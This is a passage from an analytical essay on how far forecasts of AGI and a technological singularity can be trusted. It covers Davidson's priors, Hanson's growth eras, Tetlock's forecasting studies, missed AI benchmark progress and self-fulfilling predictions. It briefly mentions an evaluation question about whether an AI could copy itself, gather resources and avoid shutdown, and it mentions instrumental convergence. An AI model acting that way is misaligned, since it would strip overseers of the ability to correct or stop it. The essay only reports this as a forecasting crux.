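| Counting from | First-year chance 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
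|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 7% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 1956 | 22% | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| 2000 | 43% | 14% | 6% | 2% |

If the first-year chance is 1/300 or less, the starting date makes little difference. The result then depends mainly on the first-year chance, which is also an arbitrary choice. Davidson based it on comparisons with other projects, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His eleven examples of scientific and technological success took a median of 75 years. He chose a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, and admitted that all his arguments for these numbers were fairly weak.

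A first-year chance of 1/300 implies a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson got higher figures when he measured effort by the number of researchers (8%) or by computing power (15%). Both were growing fast, so each future year would contain more trials. Combining several versions gave him about 8%, and he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

He also concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is far away. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, the 64 years of failure he counted reduce the chance for the next year only to 1/364. A sceptic who thinks the chance of AGI by 2036 is much less than 5% must have thought from the beginning that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. That opinion is defensible, but it needs support other than the fact that nobody has built AGI yet.

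### Objections to the method

Davidson acknowledged that his method ignores how close researchers already are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term estimates too high, because the best AI systems were still far less capable than people. The same omission could now make them too low. Someone applying the formula in 2026 would count the five years since 2021 as further failures, without accounting for what language models can do.

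Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* describes each calendar year as a trial with the same chance of success. This is unrealistic for a growing field. If the number of AI researchers had doubled every ten years since 1956, they would have done about half of all their work in the last ten years. Most of the seventy years would then be much weaker evidence than the recent ones, which is why Davidson also counted researchers and computing power.

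A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forum version of the same explanation, went further and called the method "useless", arguing that there is no clear-cut first trial, so it makes no sense to give one a probability. But the first-year chance can also be understood as a claim about the whole project. In Davidson's preferred version, a first-year chance of 1/300 means an even chance of success within 299 years. People can sensibly discuss whether AGI looks like a project of that length without agreeing on which year was the first.

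Another reader, responding to *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the method should also work for other technologies that people have long wanted, such as mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. Applying it to many of them could be a useful test. If it gave each of fifty such technologies an 8% chance of arriving by 2036, about four should arrive by then. If none did, or twenty did, that would count against the method, although less strongly if related technologies tend to succeed or fail together.

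A third reader argued from the number of people interested in the question. If that number keeps doubling until AI arrives, about half of everyone who ever wonders about the date will do so during the last doubling, so we are probably close to AI's arrival. But researchers in a growing field could have reasoned the same way in 1970 and been wrong. The argument also assumes that AI will arrive, so it is no evidence about whether it will.

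### Whether farming and industry were earlier cases

Singularities may have already happened. The economist Robin Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that the beginnings of farming and industry were both singularities, because each moved humanity to a much faster rate of growth. He measures growth by population in the early eras and by economic output in the later ones.

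| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous era | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60-fold | 10 by 2008 |

A third jump of the same size would cut the world economy's doubling time to between three weeks and three months. The article gives a week to a month, which would require a somewhat larger jump. Hanson thinks the most likely cause would be machines that can do most human mental work. If eras last for similar numbers of doublings, the next jump is already overdue. He also compares the industrial era with the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, and gets a date of about 2075 for the next jump.

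Hanson concedes that his theory is less testable than one in physics. In the original paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he wrote only that the data "weakly" suggest a new era within the next century. Two jumps are very few to generalise from, and the result depends heavily on whether time is counted in years or in doublings. Two jumps in ten thousand years imply a chance of about 0.4% that a jump will occur in any twenty years. But the same two jumps took place over about 26 doublings, or one for every 13. At today's pace, twenty years is one and a third doublings, which raises the chance to about 10%, 25 times as high. Even if everybody agreed to count doublings, it would be hard to rule out a true rate of one jump in fifty doublings or one in five.

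Economists also disagree about whether there were any jumps. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, fitted a single accelerating curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He used the same kind of explosive growth equation as von Foerster, with random shocks added. On the right scale, farming and industry look like gentle waves along a nearly straight line. In the notation of the earlier growth model, he put e at 0.55, so the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles. In his model, the median date for infinite output is 2047, and the chance that it never happens is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

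That last number assumes the equation is right. Even a one-in-a-million chance that it is wrong would matter far more, and there are good reasons to doubt the equation. Output per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820, although the equation would lead us to expect acceleration. Roodman knows that output cannot become infinite, so he concludes more cautiously that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could collapse as well as take off.

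*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) studied total factor productivity, which measures how much people produce from given amounts of labour and capital. In its data, productivity grows by a roughly constant amount, so its percentage growth slowly falls. That amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) repeated the main result and found that professional forecasts fit it too. Someone looking for precedents can therefore find two enormous jumps, one long acceleration, or three lesser-known changes of pace, depending on the study they use.

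Even on Hanson's reading, the shifts to farming and industry are examples of only part of what singularity believers predict. They show that economic growth can speed up dramatically, and hardly anyone saw them coming. But people with ordinary human brains brought about both, farming over millennia and industry over centuries, and neither shift is an example of superintelligence or of machines that design better machines.

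### Reference class tennis

People who discuss the singularity online have argued at length about which precedents to compare it with. A poster called taw grouped belief in a singularity with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and claimed that 0% of them had come true. Hanson preferred to compare the singularity with farming and industry. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called this dispute "reference class tennis". He suggested that self-improving AI could belong with the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence, in which case people should expect a much bigger change than they can easily imagine.

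Yudkowsky objects that people can choose the reference class to suit the conclusion they already hold. If a single AI rapidly improves itself, they will say afterwards that it was like the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say it was like the start of farming, and if nothing happens, they will compare the prediction to the prophecies of Daniel.

Yudkowsky accepts that past cases are a good guide when there are many of them and they closely resemble the new one. For instance, students who expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, as they had with earlier essays, so those results are a good basis for predicting when the next student will finish. He thinks self-improving AI differs too much from every precedent for this method to work, and that it is better to reason about causes and accept that the predictions will be vague.

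Hanson replied in the comments that reasoning about causes also depends on abstractions, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and that people should ask how well those have worked before. He has a point, since vague predictions are hard to refute and a person who rejects every comparison loses a useful check on overconfidence. But Yudkowsky is right that two or three loosely similar cases are much weaker evidence than a hundred student essays.

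Taw's comparison has a different weakness, because it counts beliefs where Hanson counts events. If no prophecy of a new world has ever come true, that is good reason to distrust the next one. It is much weaker evidence about how often the world is transformed, since a transformation can happen without being prophesied, as the Industrial Revolution did.

*Model combination and adjustment*, a later forum post, recommends using several reference classes and speaking of "an outside view" rather than "the outside view", which makes it harder to hide the choice of reference class. But averaging the results would not remove the problem, because somebody still has to decide which classes to include, and ten classes that a believer picked would share the believer's bias.

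### What would surprise a believer

In another forum discussion, someone asked how people who expect an intelligence explosion could ever be surprised by data. The questioner asked them to name concrete conditions and to say when they would give up and work on other problems if nothing happened.

One reader suggested that the prediction would need revising if there was no singularity within a few years of the first AI smarter than a human, or by a stated year such as 2100. It would also be a surprise if an AI at or slightly above the human level failed to improve itself rapidly, or if someone proved that human-level AI is impossible, though the reader thought such a proof would be very hard to get.

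The questioner objected that the first condition sounded like a prediction that the world will end within a few years of astronomers spotting an antimatter asteroid on course for Earth, which no one can check until the asteroid appears. The comparison is a little unfair because, unlike the asteroid, smarter-than-human AI is something companies are trying to build. But it shows why the condition needs a clear starting point. Computers passed humans at chess decades ago and still do worse at other things, so people may never agree on when AI became smarter than humans and the few years began.

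If they could agree, the test would be far more informative than waiting has been. Suppose a believer gives an 80% chance of an intelligence explosion within five years after an AI matches human researchers at every part of their work, and a sceptic gives 10%. Five years without one multiplies the odds in the believer's favour by 0.2/0.9. Someone who had trusted the two equally would then give the believer's view about an 18% chance.

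## How accurate forecasts about human affairs have been

A forecast of a singularity by 2045 deserves more trust if people can predict human affairs decades ahead. Since the 1980s, researchers have collected predictions about human affairs and compared them with what happened. They have learned a lot about predictions of up to five years but very little about longer ones.

### Experts, outsiders and simple rules

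The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test and described it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Between 1984 and 2003, he collected about 28,000 predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists. Most predictions covered the next one, three or five years. He compared specialists with well-educated people from other fields, and both groups with simple rules, such as assuming that something will happen as often as it has in the past.

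The specialists were hardly more accurate than the outsiders, and the simple rules often beat both. About 15% of the events that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened anyway, and more than a quarter of their "sure things" did not happen. The experts who appeared most in the news were especially inaccurate.

Tetlock also found that "hedgehogs", who explained most things by one big idea, predicted less well than "foxes", who combined many smaller ones. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own fields. Kurzweil looks like a hedgehog, since he derives so much of the future from a single law. That is a reason to give less weight to his confidence, although a hedgehog's big idea can still be right.

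Some reviewers of the book said that experts had done no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reply in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* that the study did not show this. It also did not show that forecasting more than five years ahead is futile, because it had no data on such forecasts.

Later work showed that some people are consistently good at short-range forecasting. In a tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011, Tetlock's team picked out the most accurate 2% of its forecasters each year and called them superforecasters. Most of them stayed well ahead of the others the next year. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that selecting such people improved accuracy by 25–40% and that training improved it by 8–12%. But those questions usually had answers within a year,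 whereas testing someone on four successive rounds of 25-year questions would take a century.

Old predictions are a poor substitute for such tests. Open Philanthropy points out that past long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, and that reliable figures for checking them may no longer exist.

### Twenty-five years ahead

Tetlock had asked some longer-range questions of two small groups, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away. The last outcomes were known in 2022.

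Experts on nuclear weapons were more accurate than the other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). Over 10 and 25 years, they easily beat the assumption that nothing would change. They also beat a rule that always predicted the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. When they gave an event a more than 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they were not simply predicting more events. On borders, however, expertise brought no advantage, with experts scoring 0.097 and the others 0.092.

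This is some of the only systematic evidence that anyone can forecast politics 25 years ahead, and it is thin. Three countries crossed the nuclear threshold, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The first group had four nuclear experts and the second had eleven, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues had chosen things that change slowly, to give the forecasters "a sporting chance".

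One explanation they consider for the difference between the two topics is that scientists understand how to build a nuclear bomb much better than why regions break away. If so, the early steps towards a singularity might be easier to forecast than its effects on society. But the nuclear experts could also study several countries that had already built bombs, and nobody can study an earlier case of machines that redesigned themselves.

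The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945.

| Years from 1997 | Nuclear experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

The experts scored better over the first 25 years because they gave lower chances and no such war happened. If one had broken out before 2007, they would have had the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. A single event would likewise reverse any ranking of people by their singularity forecasts. The experts' better record also doesn't help with the longer periods, for which the two groups gave nearly the same figures.

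Predicting a singularity by a date such as 2045 is also difficult because the forecaster has to estimate the total risk over many years. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most forecasters who began at 10% or more gave lower long-range figures than this calculation implies. Someone who gives a singularity a 10% chance by 2031 and a 20% chance by 2051 similarly implies that the risk in each five-year period falls from 10% to about 3% after 2031. She should check whether she has a reason to expect that drop.

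Tetlock and colleagues don't expect their results to settle whether long-range forecasting is possible. Sceptics can attribute any success to luck or easy questions, and optimists can blame any failure on hurried answers or an immature science. They conclude that both positions are unfalsifiable as people now defend them, and they want the two sides to state odds before the next study. If sceptics gave a 10% chance that experts would show a clear advantage beyond 25 years, and optimists gave 50%, finding that advantage would multiply the odds in the optimists' favour by five. The claim that nobody can forecast that far ahead can therefore be as hard to test as the claim that there will be a singularity, and stating odds in advance would make both easier to test.

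### Predicting society and predicting lives

In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) used two tournaments in the United States to test how well social scientists predict social change. In the first, 86 teams received about three years of data on up to twelve measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and predicted their monthly values from May 2020 to April 2021. In the second, 120 teams used newer data to predict the last six of those months. The Collaborative compared the first set of forecasts with those of 802 members of the public, and both sets with three simple methods: the past average, a random walk from recent values, and a straight-line trend.

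In the first tournament, the scientists beat all three simple methods on only one of twelve measures, and they beat the public on four. In the second, they beat all three methods on five measures, but their error in predicting polarisation was about twice that of the straight-line forecast.

The pandemic made this an unusually hard year to forecast. Many of the measures moved sharply in the pandemic's first months and then began to return to normal, so the forecasts were less accurate for the first six months than for the next six. Singularity forecasters can hardly dismiss these errors as a result of the pandemic, because a singularity would disrupt past patterns far more than the pandemic did.

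Teams did better if they used past data, kept their models simple, had published on the topic or had entered forecasting contests before. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. About half the teams relied on theory or intuition without modelling any data, and in the first tournament these teams did not do significantly better than the public.

The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and his colleagues reported in 2020, was a similar contest about individual lives. The 160 teams used data from a survey that had followed children in 4,242 American families from birth and collected nearly 13,000 variables by the time the children were nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age fifteen, such as school marks, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers withheld some of the answers to test the predictions.

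The score for the predictions was R², which is 0 for someone who always guesses the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school marks and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Many teams used complex machine learning, but the best entries did only slightly better than a model with four variables. The percentage of correct answers would have looked more impressive. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives the eviction rate in the training data as 6%, so always predicting "no eviction" would have been right about 94% of the time.

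In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions were so poor. Part of the difficulty is that events after a survey can change the outcome. If a girl's father dies when she is thirteen, her marks may fall, and nobody could have learned that from a survey when she was nine.

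The challenge shows that predictions can fail even with a lot of data and clever methods. It is weaker evidence about forecasts for whole societies, where individual accidents often average out, as small successes do across many research teams.

### Turchin's turbulent decade

Peter Turchin based his forecast of political unrest on a theory about its causes, rather than just extrapolating a trend. In a letter to *Nature* in 2010, he wrote that the next decade was "likely to be a period of growing instability" in the United States and western Europe. His warning signs for America were stagnant or falling wages, growing inequality, a surplus of young people with advanced degrees, and rising public debt.

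The theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone first proposed, compares revolutions to earthquakes. Pressure builds up slowly, and people can measure it. The trigger, such as a killing by the police, may be impossible to predict. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, calculate the pressure as a Political Stress Indicator, which is the product of three quantities:

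| Quantity | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential | Low wages relative to output per person × share of people living in cities × share aged 20 to 29 |
| Elite mobilisation potential | Low elite incomes relative to output per person × number of elites per government job |
| State fiscal distress | Public debt relative to output × share of people who distrust the government |

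Since the three are multiplied, moderate increases add up quickly. If each rises by 20%, the indicator rises by 73%.

To judge the forecast, Turchin and Korotayev counted riots and peaceful anti-government demonstrations of about a hundred people or more, using an international archive with data up to 2018. Both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010. The pattern was the same in Britain, and unrest also increased in France, Italy and Spain. They concluded the forecast had been accurate.

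The forecast deserves credit for going against the trend. Unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, so anyone who extended the trend in 2010 would have expected more calm. The ten-year limit also mattered, because without it a defender could have explained a quiet decade by saying that the pressure was there but the trigger had not come yet.

However, Turchin was judging his own forecast. In his 2010 sentence, he did not specify which events would count as instability or how many there would have to be, and he and Korotayev chose their measures when most of the decade was over. They sensibly chose riots and demonstrations, because revolutions and purges are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend. But someone who took "instability" to mean violence might be less impressed, because riots in America were more common than peaceful demonstrations in the 1960s,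 while after 2010 demonstrations were five times as common as riots. A tenfold rise is also easier to reach from the very low numbers before 2010.

It is hard to tell how much of the forecast's success was due to the model. Turchin published the details of the American version in 2013, with data up to 2011, and the British version appeared in 2017. Turchin and Korotayev say that the forecast did not depend on a separate fifty-year cycle of violence, which had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970. Yet Turchin mentioned that cycle in the 2010 letter and wrote that another peak could be due around 2020, and TIME also listed it among his reasons. If the forecast relied on both the model and the cycle, its success alone cannot show which was right.

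The five countries also can't be counted as five separate successes, because protest movements copy one another across borders and social media made demonstrations easier to organise everywhere at about the same time. Turchin and Korotayev themselves say that modern countries are too closely connected to be independent cases.

Suppose the theory gave an 80% chance of rising unrest, and a sensible person without it would have given 40%, because unrest was unusually low in 2010. The rise in unrest then doubles the odds in favour of the theory. This is useful evidence, and at least twenty historical crises that researchers have studied in detail also support the theory.

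A review of past forecasts is more useful when it also reports their errors. In 2007 Richard Cincotta and a colleague at the US National Intelligence Council used a simple statistical model and United Nations population projections to forecast the rise and fall of democracies from 2010 to 2020. Cincotta (2021) judged that the forecasts had done "surprisingly well", but said that they had predicted too much liberalisation in a decade when democracy was mostly declining. He was assessing his own work, but readers at least learn in which direction the model was wrong.

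### Progress that good forecasters missed

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, has tested forecasts about AI more directly. In 2022, it asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts questions about threats to humanity and many shorter-range questions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance.

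In 2025 the institute checked the short-range questions that had been resolved. Both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI.

| Test | Superforecasters' average chance of the actual result | AI experts' average chance |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
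| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median AI expert in 2030. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in some climate technologies.

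Language models improved faster than expected, which affected all four AI results, so the four mistakes are not independent. Even so, the superforecasters had earned their name by being right about other subjects, and that skill did not prevent these mistakes. The experts, who knew more about AI, made the same mistake to a smaller degree.

Some AI forecasts have been too late, but the enthusiasts who published dates for human-level AI in earlier decades were mostly too early, so moving every forecast earlier would not reliably correct the error. Doing well on a test also falls far short of a singularity. Someone can underestimate how soon a machine will solve olympiad problems and still be right that daily life will change slowly.

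The institute found no clear connection between how accurate people were on the short-range questions and how likely they thought extinction was. Picking the best short-range forecasters would therefore not have shown whether the worried or the unworried were right about 2100.

### One percentage point out of twenty

Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and their colleagues, including Tetlock, looked for evidence that might settle such disagreements sooner. In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), they brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a comparably drastic and lasting collapse. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

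The two groups discussed their reasons at length, but neither moved much towards the other's view. They then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of twenty percentage points between the groups by about one point, averaged over the possible answers.

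Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a warning sign is five times as likely to appear when a catastrophe is coming as when one is not. If the sign appears, someone who began at 20% should move to 56%, and someone who began at 0.1% should move to only 0.5%. Although both have updated correctly on the same evidence, the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to 55. If the sign does not appear, the more worried person's estimate falls and the gap narrows. A single result can therefore change both estimates a lot without bringing them close together, and it takes many such results to produce agreement when people start this far apart.

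The groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, whether through extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was evidently about how quickly things would happen. The study was about catastrophe rather than a singularity, and 22 people are too few to represent everyone who holds these views. But believers and sceptics about a singularity by 2045 also disagree largely about speed, and the next few years may not settle the matter.

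### Experts in what?

Governments often turn to AI researchers to learn what AI will do to society. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the world had to take seriously the warnings of the scientists and experts who called AI an existential threat. Fisher and Severini object in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that he made a divided field sound united. Experts disagree about whether artificial general intelligence would help or harm humanity, and about whether it will transform society at all.

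Fisher and Severini argue that the second disagreement is mostly not technical. It depends on whether a machine can be intelligent in the full sense, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks. People answer these questions based on their general view of history and technology. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ in mood, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed".

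They are right that someone can know how to train a language model without knowing how fast a hospital or a court will change. But they go too far in saying that none of the three questions is open to scientific proof. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure something close to whether innovations outpace bottlenecks, and better data could narrow the range of reasonable answers. The first question also matters less if people define superintelligence by what a machine can do, as Good did.

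Surveys of experts have a related weakness because somebody has to decide whom to ask. Nick Bostrom relied on surveys when he argued in 2014 that human-level AI would probably arrive by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31% of the people invited to the most recent of them replied, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's organisers had run. People who attend such conferences probably take the subject more seriously than other researchers do.

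AI experts don't all know the arguments about long-term risk either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 of them, and only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", an idea close to Omohundro's about AIs gathering resources. The least worried experts tended to know the fewest such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may look for arguments.

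Fisher and Severini want philosophers, political theorists and historians of technology to join the debate. This seems sensible, as long as nobody assumes they will forecast better. The historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that the pace of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Specialists in forecasting technology also make mistakes. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to the growth of the internet and expected the share of people using it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

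Different people are likely to be best informed about different parts of a singularity forecast. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do AI research by 2040, a 40% chance that an intelligence explosion will follow if they can, and a 50% chance that such an explosion will transform human life by 2045. The combined probability is 10%. An AI engineer knows most about the first step, but if she persuaded the forecaster to raise it to 90%, the total would rise only to 18%.

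## Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction is reflexive if publishing it changes the chance that it comes true. Forecasts about people can be reflexive because people may act on what they hear. If a government reads a forecast of a dangerous singularity by 2045 and bans the research, the forecast will probably fail, even if it was a good estimate of what would otherwise have happened. If investors read the same forecast and put more money into AI, a singularity may come sooner.

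### Banks, wheat and comets

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known account in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The belief was false at first, but people made it true by acting on it. Anyone who had spread the rumour could then point to the collapse as proof. In a footnote Merton mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people act on it. Popper called the influence of predictions on events the "Oedipus effect". *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists this among several later names for the idea.

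A prediction can change what it predicts if somebody who believes it can affect the outcome, and people can clearly affect whether there is a singularity. Merton thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. That was certainly true of the comet in 1705, when nobody could have moved it. But Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, imagines a physicist who correctly calculates that an asteroid is on course to hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer hears this, invents a way to deflect the asteroid, and the prediction fails. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

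In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck tried to define reflexive predictions. His example was an economist who forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe him and plant other crops, so there is no glut. For Buck, a prediction is reflexive if it would turn out differently depending on whether its author published it, and if people's beliefs and actions explain the difference. He added that something about the publication or its effects must be unusual or unexpected. Firch (1981), in *Futures Markets as Inverse Forecasters for Post-Harvest Wheat Prices*, reported what seemed to be substantial evidence of such an effect in real wheat markets, where prices moved in the opposite direction to the market's forecast.

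Harel objects that nobody can observe what would have happened if the economist had kept quiet. He proposes comparing how accurate a theory's predictions are before and after people come to believe it. If the economist's theory predicted wheat prices correctly for years and began to fail once farmers relied on it, their reaction is a likely cause. This is more practical than Buck's test, but it requires a series of predictions, and nobody can check how well a theory predicted singularities before people heard of it.

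### Warnings that people heed and plans that they follow

In the late 1990s, programmers warned that computers which stored the year as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Some people concluded that the warning had been false, and others that it had prevented the failures by prompting the repairs. Italy and some other countries prepared much less and also had few problems, which suggests that part of the spending was unnecessary. However, those countries benefited from software that others had repaired.

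Merton used a similar comparison. White trade unionists in the United States excluded black workers because they believed black workers would break strikes. Many of the excluded workers could find no other jobs and did break strikes, which seemed to confirm the belief. Where unions began to admit black workers, black strikebreakers virtually disappeared. Such comparisons can separate a belief's accuracy from its effects, but they require countries or industries that acted differently. A singularity that changed the whole world would leave no unaffected country for comparison.

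Plans have the opposite problem, because carrying one out looks like a successful prediction. In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September 2026 it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the goal. OpenAI had chosen the date, built the system, defined the term and made the measurements. Its success shows that it could do roughly what it had planned, but is much weaker evidence about whether an outsider could have predicted the result.

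### When a published forecast can still be correct

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because people react to forecasts. If a forecaster tried to allow for their reaction, people would react to the adjusted forecast instead, and so on without end.

In 1954 Herbert Simon answered this for elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered it for prices. Their idea was to look for a forecast that is correct after people have reacted to it. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a singularity by 2045 if people expect none, and that each percentage point a forecaster announces alarms people enough to lower the chance by half a point. If she announces a probability p, the true chance is

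0.6 − 0.5p

If the forecaster announces 60%, the chance falls to 30%, and if she then corrects her forecast to 30%, it rises to 45%. She can avoid this by announcing a probability p that satisfies p = 0.6 − 0.5p. The solution is p = 0.4, so if she announces 40%, the chance is 40%.

Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani proved that some forecast will match the true chance even after it is announced, provided the true chance changes without jumps as the announcement changes. On a square graph with the announcement along the bottom and the true chance up the side, the correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. The true chance traces an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

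If the chance of a singularity changes abruptly when the forecast crosses some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the government ignores forecasts below 30%, which leaves the chance at 60%, but restricts AI research if the forecast is 30% or more, which cuts the chance to 10%. Any forecast below 30% is then too low, and any other forecast is too high.

A third possibility is that AI companies invest heavily only if they expect their rivals to. The chance might then be 10% after any announcement below 50%, and 80% after one of 50% or higher.

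| Announced | True chance if people react gradually | True chance if the government acts at 30% | True chance if companies follow one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 60% | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 60% | 10% |
| 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 80% |
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 80% |

In the last column, 10% and 80% are both correct, so if one forecaster announced 10% and another 80%, whichever one people believed would be right. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and "hermits" if they do the opposite, as when drivers avoid a traffic jam. He finds that if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can exist even when a correct private one does not.

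This also complicates scoring. With the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster can expect 0.09 if she announces 10% and 0.16 if she announces 80%, so she scores better by steering the world towards the more predictable outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish such steering from learning, which means predicting well in the world as it is. A good score alone cannot show whether a forecaster has learned or steered.

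### How much the proof helps

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that there are no jumps. Harel gives the example of a town with ten voters, where a candidate's share can be 20% or 30% but never 25%. In a country with millions of voters this hardly matters, because a forecast that is wrong by one vote is good enough. Governments that act only when a risk passes some threshold are a more serious problem.

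But even a threshold need not cause a jump if nobody knows its exact level. If the government is equally likely to act at any point between 20% and 40%, the true chance falls steadily as the announced forecast rises through that range, and a forecast of about 31% matches the true chance.

Forecasters can also deal with a jump by randomising what they announce. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that there are always randomised forecasts that stay calibrated on a chosen set of tests, however people react. With the 30% threshold, a forecaster could announce 29.9% two times in five and 30% three times in five. The event would happen 60% of the time after the first announcement and 10% of the time after the second, so it would happen 30% of the time overall. The forecaster would look perfectly calibrated to anyone who treated 29.9% and 30%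 as the same forecast, but would have told people almost nothing about when to expect the event. Perdomo points out that forecasts can pass such tests and still be poor. The method also depends on many similar cases, such as patients in a hospital, so it can't help with a single announcement about 2045.

Even when a correct forecast is known to exist, the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera explains that this requires knowing how people will react, including how far they will believe her. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Harel adds that people may react creatively, like the engineer who stops the asteroid. Popper's argument about future knowledge applies here because people might react to a singularity forecast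 by finding a better way to control AI.

### Moore's law as a target

Moore's prediction about computer chips became a target for the companies that made them. From the early 1990s, the American semiconductor industry published a roadmap of what future generations of chips would need and when. Chip makers in other countries later joined, and the last international edition appeared in 2016. A new chip requires machines, chemicals and design software from many companies, and none of them wants to be ready years before the others. The roadmap gave them a common timetable. Moore said in a 1997 interview that his law had more or less become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it.

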